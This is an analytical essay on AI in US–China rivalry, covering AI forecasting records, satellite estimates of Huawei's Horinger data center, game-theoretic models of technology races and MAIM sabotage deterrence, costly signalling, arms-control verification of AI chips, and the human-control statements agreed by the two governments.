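For a government that only wants advice, the finding about credibility is probably more useful. Supporters of AI in intelligence hope that models will correctly recognize when a rival means what it says. In these games, that knowledge led to faster escalation because neither side treated backing down as an option. This is consistent with the earlier argument that accurate information can provoke conflict, although the models may have lacked the fear that makes people look for a way out.

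### When AI gets it right

The strongest evidence that AI can correct officials' beliefs comes from forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench project collects probability forecasts from models and people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. It scores each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081. Models were improving steadily, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

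AI systems have also entered open forecasting tournaments. One built by Mantic, a British company, beat most of the human entrants and finished eighth out of several hundred in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, which included questions about wars and politics. The experts and novices in the older study of conflict decisions barely beat guesswork, so an adviser with this record would be a real improvement.

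These systems have an advantage in dealing with enemy images because they start from how often similar events have happened, update a little with each piece of news, and work as consistently on the fortieth day of an unchanging crisis as on the first. Their weakness is that tournament questions mostly concern events that leave a public trail, such as whether two countries will exchange fire before June, for which there are plenty of precedents. There are few precedents for judging whether a leader has secretly decided to invade, and the leader may be doing everything possible to hide it.

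Companies selling to governments make larger claims. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024), a Silicon Valley contractor said its AI had put the chance of a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine at 80% four months before it happened. That forecast scores an excellent 0.04 under the rule above. But a tool that answered 80% for every crisis would have scored the same on Ukraine, and if only one of six crises became a war, it would average 0.54, far worse than tossing a coin. The company would have to publish its other forecasts before anyone could tell whether this one was luck.

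The same contractor had earlier searched public data for Chinese companies involved in the fentanyl trade and found about twice as many as human analysts had. This result is better evidence because investigators can check each company. However, the higher total does not show how many of the extra companies were innocent.

AI can also make people more accurate, which is closer to what an intelligence agency wants. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people a set of forecasting questions. Some had help from a language model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had help from one instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often such things usually happen. A control group had an older, weaker model that did not make forecasts. Both forecasting models improved accuracy by roughly a quarter over the control group.

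Oddly, the badly instructed assistant helped too. People may have benefited from having to discuss the question, or they may have ignored the assistant's worst advice. Either way, they didn't slavishly copy it, which is somewhat reassuring about automation bias. But they had no stake in the answers and no superior who wanted a particular one.

AI would not have to do much to improve on existing methods for reducing analysts' bias. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and look for evidence against each, so that they don't just collect support for their favorite. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it on 50 intelligence analysts and found little sign that it reduced this bias, and the analysts often skipped steps. Software would not skip them, and could fill in a table of twelve explanations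 and two hundred reports within minutes. Somebody would still have to decide which explanations belong in the table. In the ship case, adding a row for "ordinary industrial equipment" might have been enough.

Unlike these studies, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) looked for people with a settled belief that they wanted to keep. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their particular reasons for believing it. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later.

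An enemy image, like a conspiracy theory, can absorb contrary evidence as part of the plot. The study therefore suggests that such beliefs are easier to change than Holsti's portrait of Dulles implies, at least when someone patiently answers the believer's own arguments. But the model could support its case with public facts, and there may be no such facts about a rival's intentions. The researchers had also told the model which way to argue. To give a similar instruction, a defense ministry would first have to decide whether its officials were too suspicious or not suspicious enough.

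## How much can rivals know about each other's AI?

Officials can also be too suspicious of a rival's AI, or not suspicious enough. They have less evidence than the analysts who tried to count Soviet missiles.

### Why missiles are easier to count

Analysts who assessed a rival's missiles at least knew what to look for. A missile needs somewhere to launch from, its test flights show its range, and missiles of the same model perform similarly.

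The nearest equivalent for AI is the computer chip. Companies train and run advanced models on tens of thousands of chips at a time, in data centers visible from space. But what the chips produce also depends on algorithms, training data and engineering skill, which satellites cannot photograph. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney expects that the gap between what outsiders can see and what they need to know will grow once developers keep their best models in-house for longer. Outsiders also cannot see what a data center is used for, since the same one could run a shopping assistant and a naval simulation on the same day.

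In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its leading American competitors. DeepSeek attributed this partly to better algorithms. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Anyone who had estimated DeepSeek's capabilities from its chips would have underestimated them.

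Cold War governments owned their missiles and knew roughly how many they had. By contrast, private companies developed more than 90% of the leading AI models of 2025, according to a National Interest analysis reported by the newspaper Al Bayan. A government may therefore have to ask companies what its own country's AI can do, while its rival has to keep track of many companies.

Measures of the gap between American and Chinese AI also disagree. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor newsletter, collects several of them. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in a ranking based on which answers people prefer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the overall American lead at about six and a half months. A joint US–UK assessment found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities,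 which matter more to a military planner than which answers people prefer.

Even the amount of AI hardware a rival has is uncertain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differed by a factor of 15. It mapped more than 1,000 facilities to produce its own figure of over 24 gigawatts, which includes data centers that do no AI work. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, counters that this infrastructure is "far from opaque" because companies publish their tenders. One from China Telecom covered an estimated 5,248 AI servers. Tenders are useful evidence about hardware, but they need not reveal what the servers will do, and armed forces have good reason to keep their own purchases secret.

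### Reading a data center from its roof

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the data center's capacity using satellite images that anyone can buy.

Chips give off heat, so the analysis began with the cooling equipment. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have so few cooling towers that they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them were already running. Colored ghosting in the images showed that cooling fans were turning, and in one picture water vapor appeared to hang over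 a tower.

Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips were inside. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the opening. On that assumption, the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together have the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

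Two other clues support the power estimate. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site's substation can handle 304 megawatts and its backup generators can supply 230. Neither figure shows which chips the site uses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that estimating power from cooling equipment can also go badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Where they had another figure for comparison, though, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

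Washington can infer that Huawei's AI site at Horinger cannot match the largest American sites and will not catch up suddenly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) records land clearing in October 2023 and the first AI building running 20 months later. By August 2026 only one more building was under construction, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028. An outside skeptic can also check the fans in the photographs Epoch AI used.

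Assessing a whole country's AI computing power is much harder than assessing a single site's. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the organization often does not know who uses a given data center. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a Know Your Customer scheme, which would require suppliers to identify their clients.

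Software could also invalidate the comparison. If Huawei's customers found a training method that needed one-fourteenth of the computing, they could do at Horinger what others do at Colossus 2, and the roof would look the same. That would be an extreme advance, and American companies might make it too, but a hardware estimate can't rule it out.

A government that knew others were counting its cooling towers could also try to mislead them. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A state could copy that design to look weaker, at least until its chips ran too hot for the design to cool, or run fans on half-empty buildings to look stronger. There is no public evidence that China has done either at Horinger.

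### A capability announced but not described

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery, and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

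The companies had been more open a few months earlier. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two algorithms, one of them a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The attacks affected no system in use. The December findings were serious enough for the National Security Agency to call such discoveries a "significant threat," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The details of those findings stayed secret. Outsiders may therefore learn least about the capabilities that matter most to a rival.

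Beijing can still infer a good deal about American AI. American companies have unreleased models that helped find flaws in mathematics that specialists had long trusted. Two companies found such flaws separately, so the discovery was probably not luck, and a third developer with similar models might find them too. Both companies are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. The early move is expensive, so Beijing has reason to think the announcement is more than advertising.

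Beijing cannot tell whether an attack would take an hour or a year, or whether American intelligence can already read Chinese messages. Washington's decision to allow an announcement is only weak evidence of its intentions. An agency planning to exploit the weaknesses would normally prefer silence, because a warning leads its targets to change their systems. But the United States also has to protect its own networks, and it could hardly get thousands of companies to act quickly without telling them why.

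It is unclear whether Washington controls Anthropic and OpenAI's research on weaknesses in cryptography. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend the research, and they appear to be continuing. A foreign analyst who treats the companies as arms of the state could misread what they do next.

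Still, the announcement was also useful to China, which can use the public post-quantum standards to protect itself without knowing what the flaw is. The flaw will lose its value as everyone switches to those standards, which reduces the temptation that Early and Gartzke saw in secret advantages. Until the switch is complete, Beijing has to assume that some of its communications can be read.

### Would openness make the race safer?

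If secrecy causes this kind of worry, rivals might do better to show each other what their AI can do. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. The danger is a disaster caused by the technology itself, which harms both states equally. During the Manhattan Project, for example, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The two states never go to war in this model.

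Each state has a research capability, *x*, and chooses how much safety, *s*, to build in, from 0 to 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is

*k* = *x* − *s*.

The first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes the disaster. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably better performance leads to victory.

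| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
| 10 | 73% | 99% |

Suppose two equally capable states are bitter enemies. Each values winning safely at 1, watching its rival win safely at 0.1, and a disaster at 0. If both choose full safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.55. If one cuts its safety to 0.7, it gains a lead of 0.3. At *m* = 1, that lead wins only 57% of races, and the state's expected payoff falls to 0.44. At *m* = 10, the lead wins 95% of races, and the payoff rises to 0.67. The other state has the same incentive in that case, so both keep cutting until their safety level is about 0.22, which leaves a 78% risk of disaster.

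What the states know about each other affects how much they cut corners. The effect is easiest to see in an extremely decisive race, where the slightest lead always wins. The stronger state in this table has a capability of 1.

| Rival's capability | Risk of disaster if each state knows only its own capability | Risk if each state knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 47% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 47% | 50% |
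| 0.91 | 47% | 90% |

A stronger state that does not know how advanced its rival's AI is takes the same precautions whoever it faces. If it learns that the rival is far behind, it can be completely safe, but if it learns that the rival is just behind, it gives up nearly all its safety to stay ahead. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

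Openness therefore helps some pairs of states and endangers others, and its average effect depends on decisiveness (*m*). When luck plays a larger part in who wins, states gain less by cutting corners, and those that know they are equal quickly become careful again. For two equal states in the example, the risk falls from 78% at *m* = 10 to 56% at *m* = 5 and disappears at *m* = 2. Secretive states adjust more slowly, and a weak one may keep taking risks because it doesn't know that its rival is too far ahead to catch. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, open information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6.

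The paper supports its model with history, though not all of it fits well. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The paper also suggests that honest Soviet figures might have prevented the American missile build-up, but Washington kept buying missiles after it learned the truth in 1961. The missile build-up was also a race to own more of an existing weapon rather than to be first with a new one.

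Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when nobody knows which approach will work and to rise as a technology matures. Physicists were still publishing their results when early estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily on building the bomb and took more risks.

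What governments believe about *m* also matters. In 2023 the paper warned that hype about imminent, certain progress could make a race more dangerous. By 2025, AI Frontiers was citing forecasts that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, could arrive as early as 2027. A government that expects the first country to reach superintelligence to win everything will behave as though *m* is high, which is when openness about a close race does the most harm. American and Chinese models are 2.7% apart on one measure and half a year apart on another, so two governments could look at the same data and disagree about whether the race is close.

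### When the danger is war

In this model, a state that learns it is far behind relaxes because it has no other option. A real government could attack instead, so the discovery might make war more likely even though it makes a technological disaster less likely.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account of war to competition over AI. Hidden AI capabilities make it harder for two states to agree on who is stronger, and therefore on what settlement would be fair. Delaney thought a country could stay reasonably well informed if it kept some spies inside its rival's leading AI project. But he was more worried about the commitment problem, which spies cannot solve. He thought a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could hold that country to its promises.

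Commenters on the essay disagreed. One who had looked into the question put the chance below 10%, because hardly any imagined weapon would reliably destroy a rival's second-strike capability. Another expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product, with military uses growing too gradually to cause panic. Neither offered much evidence, but the dispute matters because a government is unlikely to start a war over a threshold it doesn't believe in. Rivals can know exactly how good each other's AI is and still disagree about what it would let them do.

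Private knowledge of AI's prospects could also draw other countries into a war. *How does uncertainty over a critical asset* (Feng, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, models China, the United States and Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. If only Taiwan knows how much AI will change the balance of power, it has reason to refuse low offers from China in the hope of pulling the United States into the war. This makes war more likely. The assumption that only Taiwan knows this is rather artificial, since American AI companies probably know at least as much as Taiwan does.

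### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to act on such fears and propose using this to create stability. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI. Sabotage could start with cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centers. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack that everyone would see, MAIM requires a state to act before its rival finishes something it may be hiding.

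How well would a state have to see? Suppose successful dominance is worth 10 to a government, carrying on with ordinary AI is worth 5, and being sabotaged leaves it with nothing. Its rival detects a bid for dominance with probability *d*, and mistakes an ordinary project for one with probability *f*. The threat deters only if

10(1 − *d*) < 5(1 − *f*).

If a rival raises false alarms 10% of the time, it has to detect more than 55% of real bids for dominance to deter them. If it raises false alarms 40% of the time, it has to detect more than 70%, because restraint then doesn't offer much protection from sabotage. MAIM can therefore work without perfect observation. But if dominance were worth 50, a rival with 10% false alarms would have to detect more than 91% of bids. Enormous stakes therefore make deterrence harder, even though they also make sabotage seem likely.

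Meeting that standard would not prevent mistaken attacks. If one project in twenty is a real bid, and the rival detects 80% of real bids but wrongly flags 10% of the other projects, only about 30% of its alarms will be correct. The other 70% could lead it to attack a country that was doing nothing unusual.

The critique in AI Frontiers argues that false alarms and missed advances are both likely. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a new model design altogether. Research is spread over many companies and sites, and progress may come in bursts. The first AI building at Horinger took 20 months to open, but a change in software could take effect in days. If each side also fears that the other is about to strike, either may decide to strike first.

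One side would also know more than the other. Security at American AI companies has been lax, while Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. But China's leading companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to use. Spies who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence can also steal what their own side needs to get there first, so a government that caught one would have trouble believing that the spy was there only to keep the peace.

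MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, adds in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear as well as hard to monitor. It also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. A cyberattack that delayed one by a month would bring little of the benefit but still carry most of the risk of retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Capable states will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it, so it is more useful to ask how to make those threats less dangerous. The original proposal had already called for ways to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, including communication and verification between the rivals. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments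 could simply choose not to make such threats, but it does not show that the threats would deter, since a government may feel driven to sabotage and still pick the wrong target or act too late.

Uncertainty could even help a little, because a government that does not know where its rival's red line is may stay well back from it. But this works only if the rival can see that restraint, and satellite images don't show a decision not to train a model. AI Frontiers suggests watching a wider range of signs, including new algorithms, talent and energy use. Some of these are useful, but algorithms are the hardest for outsiders to see.

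OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing what their models could do, so they discovered this ability only after building the models. A government can order its developers to stop short of a threshold, but they may not find out that a model has crossed it until they have built it.

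## Can rivals give each other grounds for trust?

A government gains little from deciding to hold back its AI, or to keep people in charge of it, unless its rival believes it will do so. A promise alone is not convincing, because a government with hostile plans would make the same promise. Acts that a hostile state would avoid, or agreements that each side can check, could be more convincing.

### A gesture a hostile state would not make

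A costly signal deters imitation when it lowers the sender's payoff by more than a hostile state would gain from being trusted. In the earlier trust example, a peaceful state got 4 from mutual restraint and 2 when both sides armed, so winning its rival's trust was worth 2. Suppose a hostile state would get 5 by arming against a rival that trusted it. It would then gain 3 from being trusted, more than the peaceful state would.

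A gesture that brings both kinds of state the same loss therefore cannot be used to tell them apart. If the loss is 2.5, only the hostile state would make the gesture. A hostile state has to lose more by making it, as it might by giving up the bridging equipment its tanks would need to invade across a river.

| | Peaceful state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from being trusted** | 2 | 3 |
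| **Cost of giving up the equipment** | 1 | 4 |
| **Net result** | +1 | −1 |

Only a peaceful state gives up equipment that would be useful in an attack, so a rival that sees this happen can relax. Mikhail Gorbachev did something similar in December 1988, when he announced that six Soviet tank divisions would leave Eastern Europe, along with river-crossing units useful for attacking the West.

A signal can also build trust when some hostile states would copy it. If a rival starts out 60% confident that the other state is not hostile, and three in four hostile states would copy the gesture, seeing it still raises that confidence to 67%, just enough to make restraint worthwhile in the example.

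### Which acts could serve for AI

*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) sorts costly signals by when the sender bears the cost. A public promise "ties hands" because the sender suffers only if it breaks the promise. Building a test range for military AI is a sunk cost, paid at the start. Regularly accounting for the chips in data centers spreads the cost over time. Designing models whose workings people can interpret is expensive at first, but the developer may recover some of the cost later.

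A hostile government would also gladly pay for a test range, because it too wants weapons that work. The range might therefore make a rival less afraid of accidents but no less afraid of attack. Chip accounting is more promising, because it would burden a secret military project far more than an ordinary commercial one. CSET also warned that AI companies may have different interests from their governments, so a company's signal may reveal little about what its government intends.

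Foreign observers may not distinguish a company's AI achievements from its government's. Patell and Guest (2026) cite research showing that Chinese military writers consistently treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, examines the hardest case, in which AI might give the United States enough power to threaten its rivals' survival, and considers whether Washington could convince them beforehand that it would not do so.

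"Uncertainty, Trust and Information Between Military Rivals in the Age of AI" describes two obstacles to building trust through gestures. The first is that AI could make being trusted much more valuable to a hostile state. If AI raised that state's payoff in the example from 5 to 50, it would gain 48 from being trusted, so it would willingly give up 4 to make a reassuring gesture and behave well until it no longer had to. The second is that intentions change. Today's leaders may be sincere and still lose office, or discover new ambitions once they have the power to pursue them. Public promises are weak protection against either problem, since American voters might forgive a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it.

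Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees," which would make such an attack difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted one. Some of the mechanisms they discuss depend on technology that does not exist yet. A simpler measure would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train their models to follow. Developers could rewrite those rules later, though, so a rival would need some way to check that they were still in place.

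Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure what AI can do. To fear for its survival, the rival must believe that overwhelming AI power is possible, that the United States will get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's existence. If the rival puts these chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, it sees a 10% chance of that threat. Persuading it that the chance of Washington using the power this way is only 20% would halve the overall figure to 5%, which might be enough to prevent an attack meant to stop the American project.

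### Why a promise of human control is cheap

A government gives up almost nothing by promising that a person will make the final decision. If every peaceful state and 95% of hostile ones would make this promise, hearing it raises a rival's confidence that the government is peaceful from 60% to only 61%.

A promise to keep people in control of missile launches is very hard to verify. From outside, a missile launched on a person's judgment looks the same as one launched on a computer's. An inspector in the command post could see an officer at a desk but could not tell whether the officer had a realistic chance to refuse. A software update could also remove the approval step the day after the inspector left.

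In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson), a joint publication by American and Chinese experts, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote that governments must be able to demonstrate human control, because in many systems the person does little more than give formal approval. One officer working around the clock to approve the 1,000 strikes on the first day of the Iran war would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many officers presumably shared the work, but a foreign government cannot tell how long any of them spent on each strike.

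Qi Haotian of Peking University raised a wider problem in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). AI enters military decisions at many points, so requiring a person to order any launch solves only part of the problem. A president might personally order a launch after software had classified the radar signal, estimated the rival's intentions and drafted the options. The president would have kept the promise that a person would give the order, even though software had supplied much of the judgment.

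### Inspections that reveal too much

If promises prove so little, a government could let its rival inspect its weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because enough access would expose any cheating. But inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to give inspectors enough access to deter cheating without revealing so much that their government is tempted to exploit what it learns.

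Suppose a deal is worth 5 to the state that opens itself to inspection, cheating undetected is worth 15, and getting caught is worth nothing. The state will comply only if the chance of getting caught is at least two-thirds. The last column shows what the inspecting state would gain by attacking instead of keeping the deal.

| Access allowed | Chance of catching a cheat | Inspector's gain from attacking |
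|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | −6 |
| Announced visits to listed sites | 50% | −3 |
| Surprise visits anywhere | 80% | +1 |

The inspected state cheats under either of the weaker arrangements, and the inspecting state attacks if surprise visits are allowed. No deal works, although both states would prefer a deal to an arms race. They could agree to surprise visits if the visits revealed less of military value, so that the inspector's loss from attacking stayed at 4.

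According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. That secrecy fed the suspicions described earlier. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared they would reveal its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

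Other scholars put more blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home have a strong case because the inspections a rival will accept are too weak to detect cheating. The three arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off matters a great deal even if it explains little about smaller rivalries.

### Weapons that look like ordinary technology

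In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extended this argument to 24 technologies with both military and civilian uses. They asked how easily outsiders can tell a military use from a civilian one, and how widely each technology is used in the armed forces and the economy.

| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: agreements, with several ways to check them | Warships and aircraft: agreements, checked by intelligence or limited inspections |
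| **Military use is hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: agreements, with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: almost no agreements |

The nuclear case shows why it matters how many uses a technology has. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors inside can tell which it is doing. Governments let them in because the plant reveals little about their armies or navies.

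Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone." Recognizing a military AI system may require access to its inner workings, and that access could reveal secrets about every weapon and product that uses similar software. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, said in Sisson's publication that outsiders often cannot tell whether a drone or satellite contains AI at all.

This record is cause for concern but not proof, since only a few technologies fall in the dead zone and governments had other reasons to reject limits on some of them. AI's hardware is also much easier to see than its software, and in that respect a large data center is more like an enrichment plant. Many proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements therefore start with the chips.

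### Checking an agreement on AI

One early proposal, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), would have chips occasionally record the state of the model they were training. The developer would then have to show inspectors how its declared training had produced those records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the registered chips were being used for a banned project, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Unregistered chips are a bigger problem. A register that covered 95% of a million chips would leave out 50,000, a little under half the number that Epoch AI thinks are in Huawei's AI buildings at Horinger.

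In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. Using several layers makes cheating riskier. If three independent layers each caught half of all violations, together they would catch about 88%. But much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheats.

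These methods suit rules on large AI projects, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. They would miss models small enough to train on a few ordinary machines. They might also miss a model that the armed forces copied onto their own computers after a company had trained it openly for civilian customers. None of these methods would show whether an officer had thought about a model's recommendation before approving it.

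Besides speeding up the comparison of records and images, AI could help rivals verify compliance while revealing little else. Two rivals could agree on a program that would examine a secret system inside a sealed computer and report only whether it complied. One yes-or-no answer a day would reveal much less information in a year than a single photograph. That would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

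However, each government would have to believe that the other had not hidden a flaw in the program, and the inspected side might give the program a harmless copy to examine instead of the real system. AI could also make the trade-off worse. Coe and Vaynman note that even voluntary reports can let a rival infer more than the reporting state intended, and better software would let it infer still more. Even an accurate count of a rival's capabilities can do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states in a close and decisive race may cut back on safety when they learn how close it is.

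Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they own. A ship's crew can see how a drone behaves without inspecting its code. But a violation becomes visible only after it has happened.

Many confidence-building measures work this way. Such measures make rivals more predictable to each other, often without limiting their weapons. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list Cold War examples such as direct telephone lines and invitations to watch military exercises. Their proposals for AI include crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, labels for AI-generated content, and joint exercises. They think developers can share safety research while keeping performance research secret. This seems right for labeling fake images, but a thorough safety test also reveals what a model can do, which a rival would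 want to know.

### What the United States and China have agreed

#### Lima, November 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that China's official summary echoed the White House wording. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University had already found in unofficial talks that they agreed on the principle, according to Brookings (2025).

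China had never said this before, as KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted, and it had long resisted talks on nuclear arms. The statement is therefore better evidence than a routine promise from Beijing would be. It reduces the worry that either government openly reserves the right to let a machine decide on a launch, and either would now break its word by building such a system.

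The statement does not cover the software that detects an attack or advises the person deciding. Sun wrote in the 2026 collection that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that both countries should also consider AI's benefits. Sun proposes instead that they divide nuclear decisions into steps, identify the risks at each one, and agree on red lines. Yuan (2026), reviewing Chinese debates, also finds discussion of both the benefits and risks of AI in nuclear forces.

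The diplomacy around the Lima statement was fragile. The two governments had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that these talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. By mid-2026, the statement was still their only concrete understanding about AI.

#### The Brookings and Tsinghua proposals

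The unofficial talks continued and produced more detailed ideas. In Sisson's publication, Kahl suggested that each military notify the other before exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms. Notice makes it less likely that a rival will mistake an exercise for an attack, but a state could still use an announced exercise as cover for a real attack. Kahl also wanted agreed ways to verify voices and texts on official channels, so that neither government acts on a deepfake of the other's leader.

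Kahl also proposes that the two sides exchange their principles for testing military AI, without sharing code. Each would learn how careful the other claims to be, but not whether its engineers follow those principles. A pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems would address a more serious danger. But intruders try to stay hidden, so a government might not notice that its rival had broken the pledge until a crisis.

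Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, described the competition over AI as a security dilemma. Xiao wrote that, to China, American export controls look like an attempt to contain its development. In the 2026 collection, Xiao warned that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. Xiao had once called rebuilding basic trust the only viable path, but argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Qi feared that the stronger side's AI could find the weaker side's nuclear forces, and called for mutual pledges not to use nuclear weapons first.

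China's government also presents itself as open to cooperation. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries had agreed to hold official talks and needed to work together on governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing calls its approach "human-centered military artificial intelligence." But Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries have declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI.

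#### The September 2026 channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Beforehand, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Xi called for AI to stay under human control in a speech at the White House.

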